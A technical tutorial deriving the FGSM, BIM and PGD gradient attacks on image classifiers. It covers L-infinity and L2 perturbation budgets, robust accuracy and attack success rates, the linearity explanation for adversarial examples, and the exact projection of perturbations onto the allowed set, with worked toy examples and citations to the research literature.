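# Implementing FGSM, BIM and PGD from scratch and comparing robust accuracy under L-infinity and L2 budgets

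## Perturbation budgets, white-box attacks and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. With images, the alteration is often too small for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) show an altered photograph of a pig that still looks like a pig, but the classifier labels it an airliner.

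The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) use the gradient of a classifier's loss to search for small changes to an image that make the classifier mislabel it. FGSM takes a single step, BIM takes many smaller ones, and PGD runs the same loop as BIM from a random starting point. Researchers use these attacks mainly to measure how much accuracy a classifier keeps when an adversary picks the worst small change to each image.

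Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM, the first of the three attacks, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, partly as evidence for their view that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Kurakin and colleagues (2016) followed with BIM in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, which mostly tests whether adversarial images still fool a classifier that receives them through a phone camera, and finds that very many do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and also trained networks on the images it produced, which is called adversarial training. PGD is still used for both purposes. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), for example, train and test their models with an L2 version of it in *The Role of Input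 Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes a new defence and reports its accuracy under FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and AutoAttack, a stronger ensemble of four attacks. FGSM serves there as a weak baseline, and it is useful for little more as a test. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), a group that includes Goodfellow, Kurakin and Mądry, write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that nobody intended FGSM as a strong attack for evaluating a network.

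### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

An image classifier is a function f that takes a list of pixel values and returns one score per class. Many of the published experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so it is a list of 3,072 values. Image files usually store a value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 brings it into the range [0, 1], the scale used for the budgets below.

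The scores z(1), …, z(C) are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and the predicted class is the one with the largest. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss of an image x with true label y is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of y:

```
p(c)    = exp z(c) / (exp z(1) + ... + exp z(C))
L(x, y) = -log p(y)
```

The loss is close to 0 when the model gives the correct class nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. It is an imperfect proxy for misclassification. With ten classes, a loss above log 10 ≈ 2.30 guarantees an error, because the correct class has a probability below a tenth and the winning class always has at least a tenth. A loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 means the prediction is correct, because the correct class has more than half the probability. Between those values, the prediction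 may be right or wrong.

Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights to update them so that the loss falls. An attack instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓL, to change the pixel values so that the loss rises. Backpropagation, which training already uses, can also compute this input gradient with little extra computation. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

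A toy case makes this concrete. Take a three-pixel image x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) and two classes, A and B, with logits z(A) = 2x₁ + x₃ and z(B) = 3x₂. Then z(A) = 1.8 and z(B) = 0.6, the prediction is A, and suppose A is correct. The softmax gives p(A) = 0.769 and p(B) = 0.231, and the loss is 0.263. For a two-class linear model the input gradient is p(B) times the difference between the weights of B and those of A:

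```
∇ₓL = 0.231 × (-2, 3, -1) = (-0.46, 0.69, -0.23)
```

Brightening the middle pixel raises the loss fastest, and darkening either of the others raises it too.

### What a budget permits

A perturbation δ is the change that the attacker adds to x, and the budget ε is the largest size it may have. "Size" needs a norm. Let δ = (−0.03, 0.06, −0.02). The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length:

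```
‖δ‖∞ = max(0.03, 0.06, 0.02)          = 0.06
‖δ‖₂ = sqrt(0.0009 + 0.0036 + 0.0004) = 0.07
```

Adding this δ to the toy image raises the loss from 0.263 to 0.330. The logits are now 1.72 for A and 0.78 for B, so the model still predicts A.

The perturbed images within a budget form a ball around the original image, though under L-infinity this ball is a box. An L-infinity budget of 0.06 limits each pixel separately, so it allows the three-pixel perturbation (0.06, 0.06, 0.06). That perturbation has an L2 length of 0.104, which exceeds an L2 budget of 0.07. The same L2 budget allows a change of 0.07 to a single pixel, such as (0, 0.07, 0), which exceeds the L-infinity budget.

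The two budgets allow very different changes to a real image. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, each by up to eight of its 255 steps. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker shift a single value by half its full range and leave the rest alone, spread the change evenly so that each value moves by about 0.009 (a little over two steps), or do anything in between.

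Goodfellow and colleagues looked at many tiny changes because their effects add up. An eight-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to differences that small. But if a linear unit has n weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε can shift its output by εmn. That shift grows with the number of inputs, while the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε.

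The usual budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard, fixes 8/255 under L-infinity and 0.5 under L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under L-infinity for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Changes within these limits are meant to leave the true label the same, but real attackers may not respect them. Carlini and colleagues call norm limits a highly restricted model of real threats, but think that a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. High robust accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about real attacks than low robust accuracy.

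### The attack as an optimisation problem

The norm and ε determine what the adversary can do. Carlini and colleagues recommend that a full threat model also specify the adversary's goal and knowledge. The attacks here are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success, whereas a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label.

The attacks are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute ∇ₓL. The US standards agency NIST (2025) acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, but justifies it on the grounds that white-box attacks test a system against a worst-case adversary. Another reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a design should stay secure even when its workings are public. A classifier that withstands every white-box attack also withstands attackers who know less, but one that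 withstands only those attackers may still fail against a white-box attack.

With goal, knowledge and limits in place, the attack is a constrained maximisation:

```
maximise    L(x + δ, y)    over δ
subject to  ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε       (p = ∞ or p = 2)
and         x + δ in [0, 1] for every pixel value
```

The last line, which limits the pixel range, is easy to forget, but it matters because a value below 0 or above 1 does not correspond to any image. In the toy example, the middle pixel is at 0.2, so it can darken by at most 0.2, whatever the budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) states the problem using only the norm limit, while *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) explicitly includes the pixel range.

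Mądry and colleagues treat FGSM and PGD as two attempts to find the perturbation δ inside the ball that maximizes the loss, with PGD the more thorough. Adversarial training chooses the weights that minimize this maximum loss, averaged over the data. A deep network's loss is not concave in δ, so it can have many separate peaks inside the ball, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one.

FGSM, BIM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which try to maximize the loss using a perturbation δ whose norm is at most ε. Minimum-norm attacks, such as DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, search for the smallest δ that changes the predicted label, so they return a distance for each image.

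### Robust accuracy and why attacks overestimate it

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the fraction of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. For N test images:

```
RA(ε) = (1/N) × number of images i for which
        f predicts yᵢ on xᵢ + δ, for every allowed δ
```

The allowed perturbations always include zero, so an image the model misclassifies without an attack counts as a failure at every ε. At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. As ε grows, robust accuracy can only fall or stay level, because a larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one.

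Nobody can try every δ, and computing RA(ε) exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which in practice means hopeless at any useful scale. So evaluators run an attack, call it A, and count the survivors:

```
RA(ε; A) = (1/N) × number of images i for which
           f predicts yᵢ on xᵢ and also on A(xᵢ)
```

The words "and also" exclude images that the model first got wrong but that the attack happened to push into the right class. Dong and colleagues check only the attacked image in their accuracy formula, so they would count such an image as correct. These cases should be rare when the attack is raising the loss. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid them altogether by attacking only images that the model classifies correctly to begin with.

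Measured robust accuracy can never be lower than the true value, because an attack that changes an image's label produces a perturbation that anyone can check, which proves the image is not robust. It can be higher, because a failed attack shows only that the perturbations it tried did not work.

With an L-infinity budget of 0.25, a crude attack on the toy image might darken every pixel as far as it can. The middle pixel stops at 0, the logits become 1.05 for A and 0 for B, and the model still predicts A. Anyone who ran only this attack would count the image as robust. But within the same budget, an attacker can darken the outer pixels by 0.25 and brighten the middle one by 0.25. The logits are then 1.05 for A and 1.35 for B, and the prediction changes to B.

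So RA(ε) ≤ RA(ε; A) for every attack A, and a stronger attack can lower the bound but never makes it exact. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses AutoAttack and still describes the result as an upper bound, because more powerful attacks may yet be found. Methods that prove robustness mathematically give lower bounds. Croce and colleagues leave these out of their leaderboard on the grounds that they often fall far below the true value, especially for models whose training did not include the certification.

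The inequality also determines how to combine attacks. Suppose one attack leaves 60 of 100 images correctly classified and another leaves 58, but only 51 images survive both. Robust accuracy is then at most 51%. Averaging the two results to 59% would overstate it, because an adversary can use whichever attack works on each image.

Ranking models by their accuracy under an attack can also be misleading. If two models score 60% and 55% under the same attack, the second may still be more robust, because the attack may miss more of the adversarial examples that exist for the first.

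Published numbers should be read the same way. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is at most 75.28%. Across all 98 models in that group, clean accuracy averages 87.49% and AutoAttack accuracy averages 53.44%. Bunzel objects that papers rarely report an ordinary model's clean accuracy for comparison. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture, these models lose an average of 7.59 percentage points of clean accuracy.

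### Attack success rate

Some papers report the attacker's side of the result, the attack success rate. It sounds like one minus robust accuracy, and sometimes it is, but authors divide by different things. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack flips 360 of those, leaving 540. Robust accuracy is 54%. The success rate could be any of three numbers:

| What the authors count | Result | Who counts this way |
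|---|---|---|
| Flipped images, out of those correct at the start | 360 / 900 = 40% | Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues; Dong and colleagues, for untargeted attacks |
| Flipped images, out of all images | 360 / 1,000 = 36% | Some papers, read literally |
| All images that end up wrong, out of all images | 460 / 1,000 = 46% | Cinà and colleagues |

The middle row causes confusion. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides the number of successfully perturbed images by the total number of images, which gives 36% here if "successfully perturbed" means flipped. In the same passage, it describes the measure as carrying the same information as robust accuracy, which would require 46%. Dong and colleagues change denominators within one paper, dividing by all images when the attack is targeted.

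Under the first convention, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, here 0.90 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.54. Readers cannot calculate it from the success rate without the clean accuracy. *RobustBlack* (2024) nevertheless prefers the success rate, because robust accuracy mixes a model's resistance to attack with its clean accuracy. The objection has some force, since a second model with 70% clean accuracy and a 30% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 49%, below the first model's 54%, even though it resists the attack better.

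## The single-step attack under each norm

No formula gives the worst perturbation for a deep network, but a simple one exists for a linear function. FGSM and its L2 counterpart, the fast gradient method (FGM), therefore replace the loss near x with a linear approximation and maximise that exactly. Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(x, y). For a small δ,

```
L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ
where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + ... + gₙδₙ
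```

The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as the budget allows.

### The best step under each norm

Under an L-infinity budget, every δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other pixels do. No term gᵢδᵢ can exceed ε|gᵢ|, and adding up the terms gives a case of Hölder's inequality:

```
g·δ ≤ |g₁||δ₁| + ... + |gₙ||δₙ| ≤ ε(|g₁| + ... + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁
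```

Here ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm of g, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. FGSM uses the perturbation δ = ε sign(g), which reaches this bound because gᵢ × ε sign(gᵢ) = ε|gᵢ| for every pixel, so no perturbation within the budget does better.

Under an L2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality does the same job:

```
g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε‖g‖₂
```

Both sides are equal when δ points in the same direction as g and has length ε, so the best choice is δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which is the FGM step. If g is zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged, but FGM divides by zero, so the code has to guard against that case.

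Both results are cases of a general rule in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). For every Lp norm with p ≥ 1, the attack raises the loss, to first order, by ε‖g‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. The dual of L-infinity is L1, and L2 is its own dual.

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as the one that affects it most. L-infinity limits each pixel separately, so moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Under L2 all the pixels share one budget, so FGM moves each in proportion to its gradient entry.

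Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, credit FGM to Miyato and colleagues. They also try a hybrid that divides g by its largest absolute entry instead of taking signs. The hybrid respects an L-infinity budget but changes most pixels by less than the budget allows. With the gradient (−0.46, 0.69, −0.23) from the three-pixel example, it gains about 1.1ε, while FGSM gains 1.4ε.

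FGSM formulas are worth checking before coding them. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri et al., 2018) gives the attack as x + εg, without the sign function. That step shrinks with the gradient, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly vanishes when the model gives the correct class a probability close to 1. If the three-pixel model gave the correct class a probability of 0.999, no pixel would move by more than about 0.003ε. The attack would barely change such images, and the evaluator would count them as robust.

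### A two-pixel example

Suppose a model computes the score s = 3x₁ − 4x₂, and a positive score is correct. The input (0.6, 0.3) has a score of 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. The loss rises as the score falls, so g is some positive multiple of (−3, 4). The multiple cancels in both formulas. At ε = 0.1:

```
L-infinity:  δ     = 0.1 × (-1, 1)     = (-0.10, 0.10)
             x + δ = (0.50, 0.40)
             score = 1.50 - 1.60       = -0.1   (flipped)

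L2:          δ     = 0.1 × (-3, 4) / 5 = (-0.06, 0.08)
             x + δ = (0.54, 0.38)
             score = 1.62 - 1.52       = 0.1    (not flipped)
```

FGSM lowers the score by ε times the L1 norm of the weights (7), and FGM lowers it by ε times their L2 norm (5). The prediction flips once ε exceeds the budget that brings the score to zero, which is 0.6/7 ≈ 0.086 under L-infinity and 0.6/5 = 0.12 under L2.

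This does not make FGSM the stronger attack, because its perturbation has an L2 length of 0.141, and an FGM step of that length would lower the score by 0.707, slightly more than FGSM's 0.7. The difference is small because the two weights are similar in size. If the gradient entries followed a normal distribution centred on zero, an FGSM step in a large image would lower the score only about 80% as much as an FGM step of equal L2 length.

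### When one step is enough

For a binary linear model, a single step finds the worst perturbation at any budget, as long as it doesn't push any pixel outside its valid range. The gradient points in the same direction everywhere, so the direction computed at x is still right at x + δ. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score in favour of the correct class, so the perturbation that lowers s most also raises the loss most.

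The loss can still rise by a different amount than the linear approximation predicts, because the loss is nonlinear in the input even though the score is linear. In the three-pixel example with an L-infinity budget of 0.06, the approximation gives the right perturbation but predicts a rise of 0.083, while the actual rise is 0.096.

Robust accuracy for such a model can therefore be computed without running an attack. An image survives every L-infinity perturbation of size at most ε exactly when its score exceeds ε‖w‖₁, where w is the weight vector, and every L2 perturbation of size at most ε exactly when its score exceeds ε‖w‖₂.

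This can fail when there is a third class. Take a one-pixel image with x = 0.5 and three logits that are linear in x: 1 for the correct class A, 20(x − 0.5) for B and 20(0.5 − x) for C. Brightening the pixel raises B's logit as much as it lowers C's, so their effects on the loss cancel, the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. But brightening the pixel by 0.1 raises B's logit to 2 and flips the prediction. Exact cancellation is contrived, but the example shows how FGSM can miss a perturbation that favours one rival class when the gradient combines several.

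In a deep network, the gradient also changes along the step. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) bounds the resulting error for an L2 step. The linear prediction is off by at most ε times the largest change in the gradient within distance ε of x. Both factors are small when the budget is small, but may not be when it is large.

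Kurakin and colleagues report that on ImageNet, Inception v3, a standard image classifier, misclassifies about 63% to 69% of FGSM images at every budget from 2/255 to 32/255, so a sixteenfold larger step hardly strengthens the attack. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, FGSM brings accuracy close to zero only as the budget approaches 128/255, when people cannot recognise the images either.

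### The argument from linearity

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, they argued that a linear unit is vulnerable to adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, and that deep networks behave enough like linear units to share the weakness. Until then, researchers had usually attributed adversarial examples to extreme nonlinearity and overfitting in deep networks.

An image from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If every weight of a linear unit has magnitude m, a perturbation aligned with the signs of the weights, with ε = 0.25, shifts the output by 0.25 × 784 × m = 196m. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.25 mostly cancels, and its typical shift is 0.25 × √784 × m = 7m. The two perturbations have the same size under both norms, but the aligned one shifts the output 28 times as far.

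Rectified linear units, the most common building block, pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise, which makes the network piecewise linear. Designers chose them because they are easy to train. Older sigmoid units can saturate, but practitioners tune them to stay mostly in their near-linear range. If networks are this linear, a perturbation that takes little compute to find and is optimal for a linear model should damage them too.

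Goodfellow and colleagues tested that prediction with FGSM on MNIST, using ε = 0.25 on pixels scaled to [0, 1]:

| Model | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier (linear logits) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (units that output the largest of several linear functions) | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network (units that respond only near a learned centre) | 55.4% | 1.2% |

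Maxout networks of this kind misclassify only about 1% of unmodified digits. FGSM is exactly optimal against a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s, and it raises that model's error from 1.6% to 99%. The RBF network, the least linear of the models, also makes many mistakes, but its confidence on them is almost zero.

The budget is about eight times the 8/255 now usual for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits. They also report 87.15% error for a convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, but they preprocessed the pixels, so this ε is not on the [0, 1] scale.

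High error rates alone are fairly weak evidence of linearity, because with a budget of 0.25 the gradient only has to point roughly the right way. Two other observations support the argument more directly. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along the FGSM direction for one digit, the maxout network's logits followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong predictions held over a wide range of ε. They also gave the maxout network's adversarial images to the softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. That agreement is easier to explain if both models had learned something close to the same linear classifier than if they had learned highly irregular functions. The RBF network agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time when both were wrong.

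### How the linear explanation has fared

The shift of εmn grows in proportion to n only if the typical weight m stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later pointed out that standard initialisation makes weights shrink like 1/√n, so the shift grows like ε√n. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as CIFAR-10's 3,072, so the shift should be about seven times as large for the same ε.

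They prove this scaling for a wide class of untrained networks, then test it on trained ones by enlarging CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 pixels per side. The L1 norm of the gradient still grows like √n after training, and vulnerability grows with it. Stronger adversarial training weakens this trend and eventually removes it.

Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no detail, so real high-resolution photographs are a better test. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank such photographs to four sizes and trained separate networks for each size, 192 in all. Fooling the networks generally took less distortion on larger images. For one undefended classifier of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of images fell tenfold as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. This supports the claim about dimension, but the attack is iterative, so the result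 does not show that one step is enough. They leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the networks.

Theoretical results support the linear explanation, at least for networks with random weights. Bubeck and colleagues prove that one L2 gradient step flips the output of most random two-layer networks, and they describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. The input has length √n, but a step of length about 1 is enough because the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √n. Their proof limits the network's width. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes that limit and extends the result to more layers and more kinds of unit. Its proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, the one direction the attack uses. Random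 weights describe a network before training, so neither result covers the trained networks that people deploy.

For trained networks, the best evidence in favour comes from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who trained CIFAR-10 networks with several defences and plotted vulnerability against average gradient size. The points fall close to a single curve, regardless of the defence. Penalising large gradients during training also gives about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training on PGD images. They conclude that vulnerability is largely a first-order effect. But their budget in this experiment was 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3/255, and a linear approximation should work best at such small budgets.

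Repeated steps work much better than one, which is the main evidence against linearity as a full explanation of adversarial examples. If the loss were linear across the whole ball, FGSM would already be optimal and PGD could not improve on it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* makes this objection while calling the linear theory foundational. The gap is especially clear in networks trained on single-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained one that keeps 73.9% accuracy under a single targeted step at 16/255 but only 1.5% when the same attack takes many small steps.

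The same 2026 paper reports that researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Some think networks rely on features that predict the label but that people cannot see, while others think decision boundaries tilt so that they pass close to the data. The paper proposes that adversarial examples exist because the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class has far more dimensions than the natural images of that class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, that set has about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions, while the natural images have around 20, so an image of anything lies close to the set for every class.

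Linearity explains well why a single step does so much damage and why the damage grows with the number of inputs, but it does not explain the vulnerability that remains once a network resists that step. Some researchers still use FGSM to gauge linearity. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a paper on altering images to make them useless as training data, treats a larger accuracy drop under FGSM as a sign of a more linear network. This is a rough measure at best. The two-pixel model is perfectly linear, yet FGSM at ε = 0.1 would not change its prediction if its input had a score of 0.8 instead of 0.6.

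### Aiming at a chosen class

To aim at a wrong class t, the attacker computes the loss as if t were the correct label and moves the image so that this loss falls, which reverses the sign of the step:

```
untargeted:  δ = +ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))
targeted:    δ = -ε sign(∇ₓL(x, t))
```

The L2 step likewise becomes minus ε times the normalised gradient of L(x, t). Code that swaps in the target label but keeps the plus sign pushes the image away from t. A two-class model exposes this bug, because the only wrong class is also the only possible target, so the targeted and untargeted formulas must give the same perturbation. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* targets the class with the lowest predicted probability, partly because untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues find that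 targeted attacks need only modestly more distortion than untargeted ones, and that the gap narrows as images get larger.

### Label leaking

FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, so a model trained on FGSM images can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. Their adversarially trained Inception v3 network scored 76.6% on clean ImageNet images but between 86.2% and 88.7% on FGSM images. They think this happens because a single step is a simple and predictable change. The effect disappears when the attack is iterative or does not use the true label. A network trained and tested with single steps towards the least likely class scored 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones. For testing, they recommend replacing the true label with the model's own prediction. Training that way left accuracy under FGSM at 40% to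 43%, barely above that of an undefended network, so they train with least-likely or random target classes instead. Leaking is easy to miss when it affects few images. When they re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST model, it leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000, too few to hide the damage from the attack. Robust accuracy also requires a correct prediction on the clean image, so it can never exceed clean accuracy and would not show that the attack had raised accuracy. Evaluators who use FGSM should therefore also record plain accuracy on attacked images.

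## Projecting a perturbed image back into the allowed set

An FGSM or FGM step never exceeds the budget, but it can push a pixel below 0 or above 1. An attack that takes several steps can also exceed the budget. In either case, the attacker needs a projection, which moves a point outside the allowed set to a point inside it, usually the nearest one because that undoes as little of the step as possible.

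"Nearest" refers to Euclidean distance, even under an L-infinity budget. The budget's norm only determines the shape of the allowed set. The sets here are all convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points, so there is always exactly one nearest point.

### The two projections

Ignoring the pixel range for now, the projections are:

```
L-infinity:  δᵢ  ->  min(ε, max(-ε, δᵢ))    for every pixel value i
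L2:          δ   ->  δ × min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)   one factor for the whole image
```

The L-infinity rule clamps each entry of δ to [−ε, ε]. This gives the nearest allowed perturbation because squared distance is a sum with one term per entry and the budget limits each entry separately, so each term can be minimised on its own. The nearest value to δᵢ in the interval is δᵢ itself if it lies inside, and the closer endpoint if it doesn't.

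The L2 rule scales δ down to length ε if δ is longer than that, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. By the triangle inequality, every perturbation of length at most ε is at least ‖δ‖₂ − ε away from δ. The scaled perturbation is exactly that far away, so nothing in the ball is closer to δ.

Take δ = (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5:

```
L-infinity, ε = 0.2:   (0.3, -0.4)  ->  (0.2, -0.2)
L2, ε = 0.25:          (0.3, -0.4) × 0.25/0.5  =  (0.15, -0.2)
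```

Unlike the scaling used for L2, clamping generally changes the direction of δ. Multiplying δ by ε/‖δ‖∞ would preserve the direction and satisfy the L-infinity budget, but it doesn't generally give the nearest allowed point. For δ = (0.3, −0.4) and ε = 0.2, this scaling gives (0.15, −0.2), which is 0.25 from δ, while clamping gives (0.2, −0.2), which is 0.224 away. Scaling also reduces the change to the first pixel to 0.15, although the budget allows 0.2.

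### Adding the pixel range under L-infinity

Each pixel of x + δ must lie in [0, 1], so δᵢ must lie between −xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. That is another box, and the intersection of two boxes is a box, so a single clamp does the whole projection:

```
max(-ε, -xᵢ)  ≤  δᵢ  ≤  min(ε, 1 - xᵢ)
```

Most code instead clamps twice, once to the budget and once to the pixel range, and the order doesn't affect the result. Both intervals contain 0, so a positive δᵢ can only exceed the upper limits, and clamping in either order gives the minimum of δᵢ and those two limits. Similarly, a negative δᵢ becomes the maximum of δᵢ and the two lower limits. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* from a more general theorem about projections on a line.

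For x = (0.95, 0.5), the same δ and ε = 0.2, the two clamps give the perturbation (0.05, −0.2), because the first pixel can brighten by only 0.05. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* writes both clamps as one formula on the 0–255 scale. If a pixel starts at 250 and a step takes it to 260, a budget of 8 would allow 258, but the formula returns the maximum pixel value, 255.

### Scaling and clipping under L2

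The L2 case is harder because the allowed set is only the part of the L2 ball where x + δ stays within the pixel range. Most code scales δ into the ball and clips x + δ to the pixel range in separate steps. If the original image x is within the pixel range, either order gives an allowed perturbation.

If the code scales first, the perturbation has length at most ε. Clipping then moves each δᵢ towards 0 or leaves it unchanged, because 0 is always between −xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. No entry grows in absolute value, so the perturbation stays in the ball.

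Suppose the code clips first, so that x + δ is a valid image. Scaling then multiplies δ by a factor t between 0 and 1. The new image x + tδ lies on the straight line between x and x + δ. Every pixel is within range at both ends, so every pixel of x + tδ is within range too.

Neither order is the exact projection in general, as Liang and colleagues show with a picture of a point beyond the corner where a disc meets the edge of a box. The running example has the same geometry. With x = (0.95, 0.5), δ = (0.3, −0.4) and ε = 0.25:

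```
scale, then clip:  (0.3, -0.4) -> (0.15, -0.2) -> (0.05, -0.2)
clip, then scale:  (0.3, -0.4) -> (0.05, -0.4) -> (0.031, -0.248)
exact projection:                                 (0.05, -0.245)
```

Scaling first moves the first pixel by 0.15, but clipping then reduces that change to 0.05. The result has length 0.206, so almost a fifth of the budget is unused. Clipping first uses the full 0.25, but changes the first pixel by only 0.031 even though there is room for 0.05. The exact projection changes the first pixel by the full 0.05 and uses the rest of the budget to change the second by √(0.25² − 0.05²) ≈ 0.245.

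To see what the differences cost an attacker, suppose that the loss gradient is (3, −4), which is the direction of δ. The last column gives the rise in the loss according to the linear approximation:

| Method | Length | Distance from δ | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, then clip | 0.206 | 0.320 | 0.95 |
| Clip, then scale | 0.250 | 0.309 | 1.09 |
| Exact projection | 0.250 | 0.294 | 1.13 |

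In this example, 1.13 is also the most any allowed perturbation can achieve. Scaling first reaches 84% of that maximum and clipping first reaches 96%. This fits Liang and colleagues' finding that clipping first is a much better approximation to the exact projection.

### Computing the exact L2 projection

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, derive the exact projection. If clipping alone brings δ inside the ball, the clipped perturbation is the answer. Otherwise the answer is

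```
clip(δ / (1 + λ))
```

where clip limits each entry to the range from −xᵢ to 1 − xᵢ, and λ > 0 is the number that makes the length of the result exactly ε.

The formula comes from minimising the squared distance from δ plus λ times the squared length of u. For each pixel, this means minimising (uᵢ − δᵢ)² + λuᵢ², a parabola whose minimum is at uᵢ = δᵢ/(1 + λ). If that point is outside the pixel's range, the best allowed value is the nearer end of the range. Raising λ penalises length more and so shortens the result.

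There is no simple formula for λ, but the length never increases as λ rises, so bisection can find λ. The search starts between λ = 0, where the result is too long, and λ = ‖δ‖₂/ε − 1, where its length is at most ε. In the example, this puts the divisor 1 + λ between 1 and 2. A divisor of 1.5 gives a length of 0.271, which is too long, and 1.75 gives 0.234, which is too short. Halving the interval further converges to a divisor of 1.633, which gives (0.05, −0.245).

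Setting 1 + λ to the upper end of the search, ‖δ‖₂/ε, is the same as scaling and then clipping. This common shortcut uses the right formula, but its divisor is too large whenever clipping shortens the perturbation. Twenty bisection steps narrow the interval by a factor of about a million. Each step needs only a clip and a norm, so the search usually takes little computation compared with a gradient through a deep network.

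### When the order matters

If x + δ is already within the pixel range before scaling, clipping does nothing and both orders of scaling and clipping give the exact projection. The two orders can differ only when the unscaled δ pushes some pixels out of range, so the proportion of pixels near 0 or 1 matters most.

In MNIST, nearly all pixels are close to 0 or 1. Suppose every pixel is exactly 0 or 1, and a step changes them all by the same amount, pushing a random half outside [0, 1]. Scaling and then clipping removes half of the squared length, which leaves a perturbation of about 0.71ε. Clipping first gives the exact projection in this case. It sets the perturbation to zero at the pixels pushed out of range, and scaling then divides the rest by a common factor, as the exact formula does.

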